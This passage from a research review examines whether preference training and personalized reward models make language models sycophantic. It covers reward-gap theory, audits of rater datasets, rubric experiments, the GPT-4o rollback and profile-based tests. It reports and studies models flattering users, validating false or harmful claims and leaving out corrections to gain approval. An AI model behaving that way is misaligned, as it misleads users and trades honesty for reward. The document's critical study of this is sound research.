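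Suppose four-fifths of agreeing answers beat corrections 70 per cent of the time, and the remaining fifth are crude enough to win only 1 per cent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 56 per cent of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning is −0.24, so light training would make the model agree less even though raters usually chose agreement.

When choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, raters' tilt towards agreement must outweigh the reward model's error. If all the preference probabilities lie between 10 and 90 per cent, and the reward model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, an average log-odds above 0.22 guarantees a positive gap, and Group B's is well above that, at 0.85.

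### Testing the mean-gap condition

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models have such a gap by adding hints of the user's belief to factual questions. In one version, the user adds "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In another, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to support the user in 64 answers and to be accurate in another 64. They then scored the answers with public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

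The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. This share was similar for all the reward models, and the larger ones were no safer. The reward favored the correction on most prompts, so optimization should have helped.

A second experiment tested this prediction with best-of-N sampling from a different language model. Choosing from more samples increased agreement on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and reduced it on the others. The researchers also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

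The sampling result is less independent than it looks, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. It mainly shows that a gap measured on one language model's answers carries over to another's. The instructions used to produce the answers could also have affected their style. The model writing supportive answers was instructed not to admit that the user might be wrong, so those answers may have sounded more confident, and the reward models may have given them higher scores for that confidence. Some prompts involved no factual question, such as one that asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue. None of the reward models took the rater as an input, so the tests support the general mechanism but don't measure what conditioning adds to it.

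*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives another reason to expect that rewards can change a model's claims without changing its knowledge. It measures the association between the facts available to a model and the model's claims on a scale from 0 to 1. Training for user satisfaction cut the association from 0.575 to 0.269. The model's beliefs, as estimated through multiple-choice questions, deteriorated much less. A policy trained on group B's rewards could likewise have learned the true answer but not give it.

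### How far a good starting model helps

The example's even starting odds overstate the probability of the false answer, since current models would rarely say that vaccines cause autism. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost always gives the same answer, and Shapira and colleagues say that this effectively removes the increase.

How much protection this gives depends on β, the weight of the KL penalty. If the model starts out giving group B the false answer 1 per cent of the time, training on group B's rewards raises this to 5 per cent with β at 0.5 and to 98 per cent with β at 0.1. These figures assume that training finds the best policy. If the false answer starts out rare enough, a real run may never sample it and so can't reinforce it. Rezk and colleagues' results also show that a reward model can rank answers well while hardly changing what a language model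 writes.

The risk is greatest where the model is uncertain, as with recent claims, obscure topics and questions of emphasis. For example, the model may initially be about as likely to lead with a vaccine's rare side effects as with its benefits, so a small difference in reward can decide which one a group hears first.

Shapira and colleagues also calculate the penalty on agreement that would cancel the increase while changing the trained policy as little as possible. For group B, it is 0.85, equal to the gap. The penalty would only return the policy to its starting rate of true answers. To apply it, a developer would have to know which beliefs are false.

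### The dispute over personal rewards

Tolety, Mika and colleagues argue in *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment* that personalizing with today's methods "will almost inevitably induce sycophantic behavior". One reason they give is that users find it harder to leave a chatbot that knows them well, so companies will optimize for satisfaction, and agreeing with users is an easy way to satisfy them. On questions with a verifiable answer, they would let personalization change only the style of the answer. They worry more about subjective questions, where nobody can check whether a model is considering the user's perspective or just repeating it.

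"Almost inevitably" overstates the theorem, since training can also reduce agreement when raters reward corrections. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that information about the user did not increase sycophancy in one model, GPT 5.1, and argues that a model can adapt to people while still challenging them.

Personalization could also hide disagreement from the people who have it. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) point out in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that a system can look pluralistic across all its users while mirroring each user's own views. In the two-group example, with group B at 40 per cent, raters pick the true answer 66 per cent of the time and the conditioned policy gives it 65.5 per cent of the time. An auditor who looked only at these totals would conclude that the model reflects its population almost perfectly,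 even though group A hardly ever sees the false answer and group B seldom sees the true one.

Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to state the limits of a view, point out conflicts with other reasonable views, and change position only for a reason. They write mainly about values. An auditor could check facts more simply by comparing answers to the same question within each group.

*A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) likewise lists echo chambers and a fragmented public debate among the risks. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which personalizing political arguments, including with personalized reward models, made only a small difference to how persuasive they were. That finding is less reassuring here, because a model can tell people what they already believe without having to persuade them.

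*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) makes the fullest case for personal rewards. Gârbacea argues that a single reward serves an average user who may not exist. Someone with minority preferences on formality, detail and tone gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. Raters also come disproportionately from English-speaking, Western and educated populations, so pooling ratings imposes their norms on everyone else. In response to the charge that personalized models manipulate people, Gârbacea argues that pooled ones do too, by making everyone more alike.

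These are good arguments about taste, and the evidence so far mainly casts doubt on how much personalization would help. Gârbacea also calls personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning it helps some users and harms none. That is plausible for tone and length, but in the two-group example personalization harms group B on facts, because group B loses the correction that group A's ratings had supplied.

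Gârbacea anticipates part of this and proposes "bounded personalization". Style, tone, length and format would vary freely, value-laden topics would need safeguards such as transparency and user control, and factual accuracy would stay the same for everyone. Tolety and colleagues ask for something similar, but they and Gârbacea disagree about whether developers can keep to it.

One difficulty is telling raters' tastes from their errors. Gârbacea treats preferences for confident assertions and for acknowledged uncertainty as equally legitimate, but a preference for confident assertions can reward overconfidence, which is a calibration failure.

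Enforcement is also difficult. The safeguards Gârbacea proposes include reward models that people can inspect, estimates of how sure the system is about a user's preferences, and attempts by testers to provoke harmful adaptation. Developers could use these to discover that group B is getting a different answer, but not to determine which group is right. They couldn't determine that from the ratings either, because the reward model would fit the same choices equally well if the labels on the true and false answers were swapped.

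## Whether raters reward agreement over correctness

A reward model can learn a group's errors only if raters choose false answers that fit someone's beliefs. The best-known evidence that they sometimes do is in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers analyzed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which Anthropic's crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. A regression then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being picked, with the other features held constant.

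An answer's agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of whether raters chose it. But raters also favored truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

A second experiment tested whether a reward model would favour agreement over truth. A user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and the reply either agreed persuasively, corrected the user without explanation, or corrected the user and explained why. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply above the explained correction 45 per cent of the time.

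The 95 per cent figure is weak evidence that agreement was rewarded over correctness. Sharma and colleagues chose each agreeing reply as the best of 4,096 samples according to a similar reward model, while people wrote the corrections without supporting detail. A reward model that simply gave detailed replies higher scores would produce much the same result. The 45 per cent figure comes from a fairer comparison, although the agreeing replies were still selected in the same way.

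Five crowdworkers also compared each agreeing reply with the explained correction, without access to the internet. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them had stated the misconception themselves, so unlike Eve in the Great Wall example, they had no reason to enjoy the agreement. When they chose wrong, they seem to have been more like Carla, who wanted the true answer but couldn't tell which one it was.

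### An audit of three datasets

Agreement is often the right response, so a preference for agreeable answers isn't necessarily a preference for false ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to separate the two with the automated grader described earlier. In a further test, its flags for inappropriate agreement matched the experts' consensus on 92 of 99 examples.

That test checked only the flags, but the audit relies mainly on the seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, on which graders agree less. The default grader and Claude 4.5 Sonnet agreed only 54 per cent of the time on which of two replies was more validating, or whether the two tied. But all three graders tested found the preferred answers more agreeable on average in every dataset, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

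The audit covered HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Its margin is the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable (%) | Tied (%) | Preferred answer less agreeable (%) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +8.6 |
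| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 |

The many ties in Community Alignment explain only part of its low margin. With ties left out, raters picked the more agreeable answer 59 per cent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 per cent in Community Alignment.

Much of this preference was for agreement that the user's claim deserved, as the margins for different kinds of claim show.

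| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The troubling row is the last one, the moral and interpersonal category, which covers cases such as a user who wants to punish a negligent landlord with fake reviews from several accounts. When users made invalid claims of this kind, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favored the more validating answer, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favored the less validating one.

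The pattern is weaker for inappropriate agreement. In Chatbot Arena, the grader flagged only the preferred answer for it in 10.9 per cent of pairs and only the rejected one in 8.8 per cent. In HH-RLHF the figures were 8.8 and 6.4 per cent, and in Community Alignment they were almost equal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

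That describes the raters fairly, but training can amplify a small preference. In the Chatbot Arena figures, a flagged answer beats an unflagged one 55 per cent of the time. If a reward model learned exactly that preference, and the starting model gave flagged answers half the time, training would raise their share to 61 per cent with β at 0.5 and to 89 per cent with β at 0.1. Shapira and colleagues predict this kind of increase when agreeing answers have the higher average reward. The calculation assumes that the two kinds of answer don't differ in any other way. The audit didn't adjust for length or quality, whereas Sharma and colleagues' regression tried to.

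Raters also disliked answers that wrongly challenged a valid claim. In Chatbot Arena, the grader flagged only the rejected answer for this in 6.3 per cent of pairs and only the preferred answer in 2.2 per cent. This preference is sensible, but if most claims in the training data are valid, a reward model can predict raters' choices well by rewarding agreement in general, and it may then reward agreement with false claims too.

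### Who rates, and how they are asked

Raters judged answers under different conditions in the three datasets. Chatbot Arena's voters are members of the public comparing answers to their own questions. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a study of their values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a Chatbot Arena voter may pick whichever answer pleases them, while a Community Alignment rater may weigh the values an answer expresses.

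This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that false beliefs affect ratings most when the person who asks the question also rates the answers. But the datasets also differ in other ways. About 92 per cent of the HH-RLHF examples contain a factual claim, compared with 59 per cent in Community Alignment, and Chatbot Arena has more users who seem closed to correction. Language is a less likely explanation, since the margin in the English part of Community Alignment was only 0.7 points. The audit did not isolate the effect of the rater's role, which would require showing the same pairs of answers to people with different instructions.

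The margin also depended on the user's attitude. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but seemed open to correction, the margin was −3.5 points, so voters leaned towards the less agreeable answer. For valid claims, the margin was 21.8 points among users who seemed closed to correction and 13.4 among those who seemed open. A person's openness to correction may vary between questions, and a single user vector would miss that variation.

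People also liked agreement in experiments with live chatbots. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated the quality of a sycophantic model's replies 9 per cent higher than those of a model that didn't flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were especially likely to feel that it understood them, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to call its advice objective. Because the other 45 per cent chose differently, there is a reason to personalize, but a reward model fitted to these choices would also reward flattery for the majority who chose it.

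Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that challenging users lowered their approval of a chatbot more than extra flattery raised it. They gave GPT-5.4 mini four sets of instructions. On a test where a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the ordinary version and 8.7 per cent for the most sycophantic one. About 400 people then each used one of the four versions to discuss policy or improve an email. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions above the ordinary one.

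The policy questions, such as whether to adopt a four-day working week, have no correct answer, so the participants' ratings show that they disliked being contradicted, or disliked the chatbot's tone when it contradicted them, not that they preferred falsehoods. In the formula used for Carla, Dan and Eve, the ratings reflect *s* and *a*, the terms for style and agreement, but can't be used to estimate *t*, the weight on truth.

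### How a kind value becomes a reward for agreement

A language model used in place of human raters can score answers using written instructions, called a rubric. In their second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant rubrics can make a model more sycophantic.

The researchers began with 3,602 labels from a catalogue of values that AI models had expressed in real conversations. Claude 4 Sonnet estimated which values carried a risk of sycophancy. For each of the 200 most likely values, it then predicted how a judge who prioritized that value would choose in 20 test cases. The researchers kept the values for which it predicted the sycophantic choice in at least 17 cases, then selected 20 that covered different themes, including empathy, courtesy and mentorship.

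Claude Opus then wrote two rubrics for each value, one that emphasized it and one that favored its opposite. The instructions for writing them didn't mention sycophancy, but under the social harmony rubric, the judge should favor answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", and under the supportiveness rubric, it should penalize answers that "challenge the user's position". In both, a reasonable aim, such as kindness, becomes a rule about whether to agree with the user.

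The researchers trained a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each rubric. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, the judge scored them from 1 to 5, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. After 1,000 steps, the researchers gave every copy the same 3,328 test messages.

| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement (%) |
|---|---|
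| Emphasizes the value | 39.88 |
| Neutral | 37.89 |
| Favors its opposite | 36.93 |

The gap between the emphasized and opposite rubrics averaged only 2.95 points, but it had the same sign for all 20 values. If the signs were random, that would happen about once in a million tries. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. It grew throughout training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500.

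The comparison somewhat overstates the harm from the rubrics, because many of the opposite rubrics explicitly reward accuracy and correction. Compared with the neutral rubric, emphasizing a value added 2 points. The researchers had also picked values likely to show the effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, some rubrics increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows how a rubric can cause sycophancy but doesn't estimate how often rubrics do.

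One of the randomly drawn values, "context-awareness", is directly relevant to personalization. Its rubric rewards "tailoring tone, framing, and content to align with the user's evident worldview", and emphasizing this value increased inappropriate agreement. Tone is a matter of taste, but rewarding content that fits the user's worldview gives the judge a reason to score a false answer higher if the user already believes it. A developer who writes a rubric for each user could make the same mistake by including the word "content".

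### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing it on April 25, changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

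The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own but together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It also said ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

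OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on user approval. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and it did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

This episode is the clearest case of user approval helping to make a deployed chatbot more sycophantic, although OpenAI published no experiment separating the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI pooled the ratings across users, and the harms it describes are mostly emotional, so the episode doesn't show a model giving different groups different facts.

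In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised more personalization, because "a single default can't capture every preference". Letting users choose among several personalities could serve that aim without changing the model's factual claims. Fitting a reward to each user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would be riskier, because the ratings of users who prefer correction would no longer offset those of users who prefer agreement.

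### How much preference training adds

Chatbots may also learn sycophancy before any rater has compared two answers. Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) traced sycophancy through three families of open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Their three tests measured whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, echoes users' opinions, and flatters people who ask for personal advice.

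After instruction tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 per cent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. On the test closest to factual accuracy, it made two of the three models less likely to abandon a correct answer.

These results don't completely rule out raters as a source of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues also found a pattern in each model's internal activity that tracks sycophantic answers. In all three families, the preferred answers in the training data matched this pattern more strongly than the rejected ones. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the instruction data, so some of their raters' tastes may have entered that way. The three models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

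### Factual preferences by group

All of these results pool the raters, and a small pooled margin can hide large differences between them. If half of Community Alignment's raters had a margin of +20 and the other half −17, the pooled margin would still be +1.5. A reward model that takes the rater's group as an input could learn both groups' margins.

No published study appears to break down raters' choices between true and false chatbot answers by group. The Meta audit comes closest because it reports separate figures for Community Alignment's US raters. When users made invalid factual claims, these raters favored the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points. That figure is based on 375 pairs of answers. Each choice among four answers yields three pairs, so there may have been only 125 separate decisions, in which case the margin of error could be as large as 12 points. The audit gives no matching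 figure for the other four countries.

The closest study of groups with different factual beliefs is *Conversational AI and equity through assessing GPT-3's communication with diverse social groups* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2024), in which participants discussed climate change or Black Lives Matter with GPT-3. The quarter who most doubted the facts of climate change reported a worse experience than everyone else, as one would expect if people mark down answers that contradict them. But GPT-3 also used more negative language with people who held minority opinions, and a reward model fitted to their ratings couldn't separate a dislike of being contradicted from a dislike of that language.

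The same doubters moved further towards accepting climate change than other participants did. Part of this difference may be regression to the mean, since people selected for extreme answers tend to give more moderate ones the next time. Still, the result suggests that someone can rate a conversation poorly and learn from it. A reward model fitted to such ratings would then discourage conversations that people learned from.

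Other evidence suggests that differences between groups may be small. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports no significant link between crowdworkers' politics and their errors in judging whether political statements were true. But those workers were asked to judge truth, whereas someone comparing chatbot answers is usually picking the better one. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans check headlines with left- or right-leaning chatbots. A correction lowered trust in false headlines whether or not the chatbot shared the participant's politics. However, participants also followed the chatbots when the chatbots were wrong, and the researchers measured trust in the headline, not approval of the answer.

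A fairly small study could test this directly. Researchers could reuse Sharma and colleagues' misconceptions, ask raters beforehand whether they believe them, and match the true and false answers for length and tone. If raters with one belief picked the true answer 70 per cent of the time and those with the other picked it 60 per cent of the time, about 360 people per group, each making one choice, would usually be enough to detect the difference.

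## Whether models that know the user get facts wrong

No published study appears to have tested directly whether a rater-conditioned reward model scores a false answer higher for users who believe it. Ma and colleagues give some reward models a profile of the user, but their benchmark measures how well answers fit the user rather than whether they are true.

The nearest result on correctness is in *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025). The researchers took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it to individual users. They then ran it on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. The test's reasoning section pairs correct solutions to math and coding problems with incorrect ones. After fine-tuning on Reddit summaries, which left little room for personalization, the model's RewardBench scores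 barely changed. After fine-tuning on two other datasets, the model was much better at predicting users' choices but substantially worse at reasoning and safety. The researchers call this loss the "personalization tax".

Fitting a reward model to one person can therefore damage its ability to recognize a correct answer. But the test doesn't show whether the new errors match that person's beliefs. They could also come from fine-tuning on a narrow set of judgements, which often weakens skills a model already had and would hurt every user in much the same way. Training only a short vector for each user, with the shared part of the model frozen, should do less damage of this kind.

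Nearly all the other evidence comes from a simpler setup, in which researchers put a description of the user, or some of the user's past conversations, into a chatbot's prompt. The chatbot hasn't been trained on that user's ratings, so if the facts it states change, the change must come from something it learned earlier, perhaps that raters in general like agreement. These studies bear on conditioned rewards only indirectly. They show whether information about a person affects which facts a language model states. A model that ignores a profile in its prompt might still learn to use one if training rewarded it for doing so.

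### Playing a person and answering one

Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that the same model answered 62 per cent of objective questions correctly with the persona of an Obama supporter and 54 per cent with that of a Trump supporter. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *TriAlign* as evidence that personas create gaps in accuracy. They take such gaps as a sign that some groups may systematically receive less accurate answers.

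However, Gupta and colleagues told the model to adopt the persona itself. A model playing a Trump supporter may give the answers it imagines such a person would give, including stereotyped ones. Its accuracy might not drop if it were only told that a Trump supporter was asking the question. The figure shows that a few words about identity could change the factual answers of a model that is now old, but it doesn't measure the answers either group of users would have received.

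### A profile that fits the user's claim

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested descriptions of the user in the third experiment of their sycophancy study. They generated 3,298 messages, each designed to draw agreement from one of 953 synthetic personas. Every message contains a claim that the researchers had labelled for validity in advance. The claims cover facts, morals, the user's view of themselves, the user's own work, and the nature of AI.

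Fourteen models answered the same messages with different text placed before them. In some conditions the text was a one-paragraph profile, either of the persona the message was written for or of someone else. In others it was a conversation of about 32,000 tokens. The automated grader from the audit of human preferences then flagged replies that failed to challenge claims that needed challenging.

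| Text placed before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then the persona's past conversation | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then an unrelated science conversation | +2.42 |
| A persona's conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Unrelated science conversation, no profile | −1.45 |
| Someone else's profile | Little change |

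Without any added text, the models agreed inappropriately about 22 per cent of the time, assuming the messages divide evenly by how open the user seems to correction, as the design intends. Adding the matching profile therefore made such replies about a third more common. The rate rose for all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

Someone else's profile had only a small effect, which rules out the simplest explanation, that any extra paragraph about a person makes a model more agreeable. But a different persona's conversation did raise agreement slightly, while math and science questions of the same length lowered it, so personal conversation seems to have some effect no matter whose it is.

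The user's tone mattered more than the profile. With no profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to correction and 14.0 per cent of messages from users who seemed open to it. That 20-point gap is nearly three times the effect of the matching profile.

It is unclear how much of the effect concerns facts, because the headline figure combines five areas and facts are only one of them. Because the researchers designed each message around one persona, a matching profile can also supply background that makes the message more believable. If a profile lists the user as a nurse, that is some reason to trust the user's account of a hospital shift, but no reason to accept that vaccines cause autism. The grader, which tends to flag too many replies, may also count a warmer tone as agreement.

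### Wrong answers drawn from a user's history

A model can also get a fact wrong because something in the user's past conversations distracts it. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built a test called PFQABench to provoke such errors. They took the chat histories of 500 users from an existing dataset and matched them with factual questions that resembled each user's conversations but couldn't be answered from them. For example, a user who had chatted about a favorite film might be matched with a question about where a different film's director was born. Half of the 1,000 questions are factual, and the rest are about the user and require the history.

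The researchers tried four ways of supplying the user's history to three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some methods retrieved relevant passages, while others summarized the user in a profile. Accuracy on the factual questions ranged from 8.8 to 40.4 per cent. With the retrieval method, accuracy fell steadily as the researchers included more of the history.

These scores are very low, but the main results don't include the same models' accuracy without a history, so the size of the drop is uncertain. One clue is that most of the scores rose to around 80 per cent when Sun and colleagues used their own correction method to cancel the history's effect inside the model.

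The prompts probably explain part of the drop. The retrieval prompt included the instruction to "answer the question based on the relevant chat history", and the prompts for the other methods were similar. Because the history didn't contain the answer, a model that followed the instruction might reasonably reply that the user had never mentioned the subject. The grader would mark that reply wrong because it lacked the correct answer, so the low scores may include refusals as well as false statements.

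Sun and colleagues also compared a model's internal representation of its reply with and without the history, and found that the two were less alike when the personalized reply was wrong. They interpret this as personal information becoming entangled with factual knowledge. But a wrong reply names a different person or place from a correct one, so we would expect some difference in representation. The comparison measures how far the reply is from the model's usual answer, but doesn't show whether it moved towards anything the user believes.

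In another experiment, small language models played students and asked a larger model, the teacher, about facts they didn't know. Students with a personalized teacher were 10.5 per cent less accurate on average than students with an ordinary one. However, the ordinary teacher was prompted to give a detailed, step-by-step explanation suitable for a beginner, while the personalized teacher was prompted to give a concise answer based on the chat history. This difference in teaching style could account for much of the gap.

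PFQABench is good evidence that irrelevant personal context can cause a model to give wrong answers. It is weak evidence about sycophancy, because the researchers chose user histories for similarity in topic, not for mistaken beliefs. Two users with different histories might get different wrong answers, but neither answer would repeat what the user already believed.

### Small losses of accuracy, large changes of slant

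*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured errors and bias separately. It tested 13 models with no information about the user, with a profile, with retrieved memories of past conversations, and with both.

To test accuracy, researchers rewrote questions from benchmarks of common sense, school math and general knowledge to sound like a user's own, and added a user profile irrelevant to the answer. Across three models and three benchmarks, nine results in all, the profile lowered accuracy by at most 4.3 per cent.

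More often, the profile changed how the model presented the answer. When a retired police officer asked how GDP differs from GNP, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a correct definition and then added that GDP is a little like crime statistics. An automated judge scored replies from 0 to 100 for how well they avoided irrelevant personal details like this one. Some models avoided them almost completely and others hardly at all.

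The changes were far larger when users asked for an evaluation. In these tests, the profile included a preference, such as admiration for one school of philosophy and contempt for another. The user then asked a neutral question about a philosopher from one of the schools. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be at fault. The table shows the scores for some of the models, where 100 means no sign of the problem.

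| Model | Irrelevant details: no profile | With profile | Sycophancy: no profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100 | 97.3 | 99.5 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 86.3 | 76.2 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 26.5 | 49.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4 | 10.7 | 55.1 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100 | 60.0 | 100 | 46.5 |

The sycophancy scores need some caution because the judge may have been penalizing something besides sycophancy. Two of these models scored around 50 without a profile, when they had seen no user preference to lean towards.

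A second experiment avoids that problem. Wang and colleagues reversed only the preference in the profile and kept the question the same, and 94.8 per cent of the replies switched to the opposite slant. The change in preference must have caused the switch.

Whether a philosopher deserves admiration is a matter of opinion, so a model can change its verdict to suit the user without saying anything false. But it has to select different facts to support each verdict. In one reply to an admirer of logical positivism, a model wrote that J. L. Austin's contributions would probably meet with a good deal of skepticism. A user with the opposite taste would presumably have read more about what Austin got right. The two users could form different impressions of Austin, as readers could from the two accurate descriptions of a cancer screening test.

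Models also left out useful information when they were given a user's profile. The researchers asked for advice on behalf of 50 personas, pooled the suggestions, and had a language model judge which ones would be useful to each persona. Across the 13 models, replies covered an average of 81.3 per cent of the useful suggestions without a profile and 43.5 per cent with one. These figures count only suggestions judged useful to that persona, so the drop doesn't reflect the removal of irrelevant advice. When the question was about earning extra income, the models steered young personas towards online surveys and female ones towards selling crafts.

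Asking a model to consider whether it needed the personal information before answering reduced irrelevant details, the more superficial problem, much more than it reduced sycophancy. With both a profile and memories, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 15.6 to 91.0. GPT-5.4-mini's score for avoiding sycophancy rose from 20.3 to 48.0, still far below the 99.5 it got when it knew nothing about the user.

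### Why a random profile changed so little

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) seems at first to contradict the Meta result. Kelley and Riedl gave nine models 999 multiple-choice questions on law and philosophy, each with ten options. The user then said they strongly believed one of the wrong options. In half the trials, the prompt also described the user's age, education, income, personality and intelligence.

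Most of the loss in accuracy came from the stated belief, which lowered accuracy by an average of 14 percentage points in philosophy and 15 in law. With the description added, the losses were 15 and 16 points. The description made no significant difference to how often eight of the nine models agreed with the user in philosophy, or seven of the nine in law. Mistral Small agreed less often with a description (57.2 per cent of the time) than without one (67.8 per cent).

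*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) also finds that a false belief stated by the user is enough to cause errors, even without a user profile. With reasoning switched on, 56.1 per cent of the answers Qwen had first been uncertain about became wrong in the direction of the user's belief, as did 39.8 per cent of Doubao's. This fits the expectation that user pressure matters most where a model has no firm answer.

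The Meta study and Kelley and Riedl's differ most clearly in their profiles. Kelley and Riedl drew every trait at random, and none was related to the question. Knowing that someone is 40, retired and conscientious gives a model little reason to think they want a particular answer about contract law. Unrelated profiles also had little effect in the Meta study, which tested someone else's profile with the same messages, models and grader as the matching profile.

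The task also matters, because random profiles did change replies in Kelley and Riedl's other experiments. In debates on subjects such as biofuel, an automated judge found the reply written with a profile more open to the user's view 70.4 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean no effect. A passage of similar length about Washington, DC, made no difference. When people asked for personal advice, a profile instead made the models more likely to question the user's framing. The judge found the reply written with a profile more accepting of that framing only 26.8 per cent of the time.

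Kelley and Riedl explain this by the role the model plays. An adviser can use personal details to make a diagnosis, while a debating partner uses them to find common ground. That is plausible, but the measures also differ. The judge in the debates looked for words such as "might" and "perhaps", so a reply could count as more open without giving up any factual claim. In the law and philosophy tests, the model could reply only with a single letter, so it could not hedge or quietly omit a correction. The Meta grader can count both hedging and omitted corrections as failures.

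Sample size explains less of the difference. With about 500 questions per subject and a model that agrees with the user 30 per cent of the time, the margin of error on a change in that rate is nearly 6 points. A 7-point effect could therefore go unnoticed in some models. But the average extra loss of accuracy over all nine models was only about 1 point, so a 7-point effect in all of them is unlikely.

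The profiles are therefore the most likely explanation, though the format may have contributed. Researchers could test this by pairing matching profiles with multiple-choice questions. The matching profile is the more relevant case for personalized reward models, because a reward model fitted to someone's choices learns which answers that person likes, which a list of random traits doesn't show.

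In both studies, the user states the disputed claim, so the model can agree with it without using the profile. Neither study reports how a profile alone changes the answer to a neutral question, where conditioning should matter most. Wang and colleagues' reversal experiment has the right design for this, but they applied it to opinions about philosophers. Someone could repeat it with settled facts by giving the model one profile of a user who trusts vaccines and another of a user who distrusts them, then comparing the answers to the same question.

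### What people accept from a model that knows them

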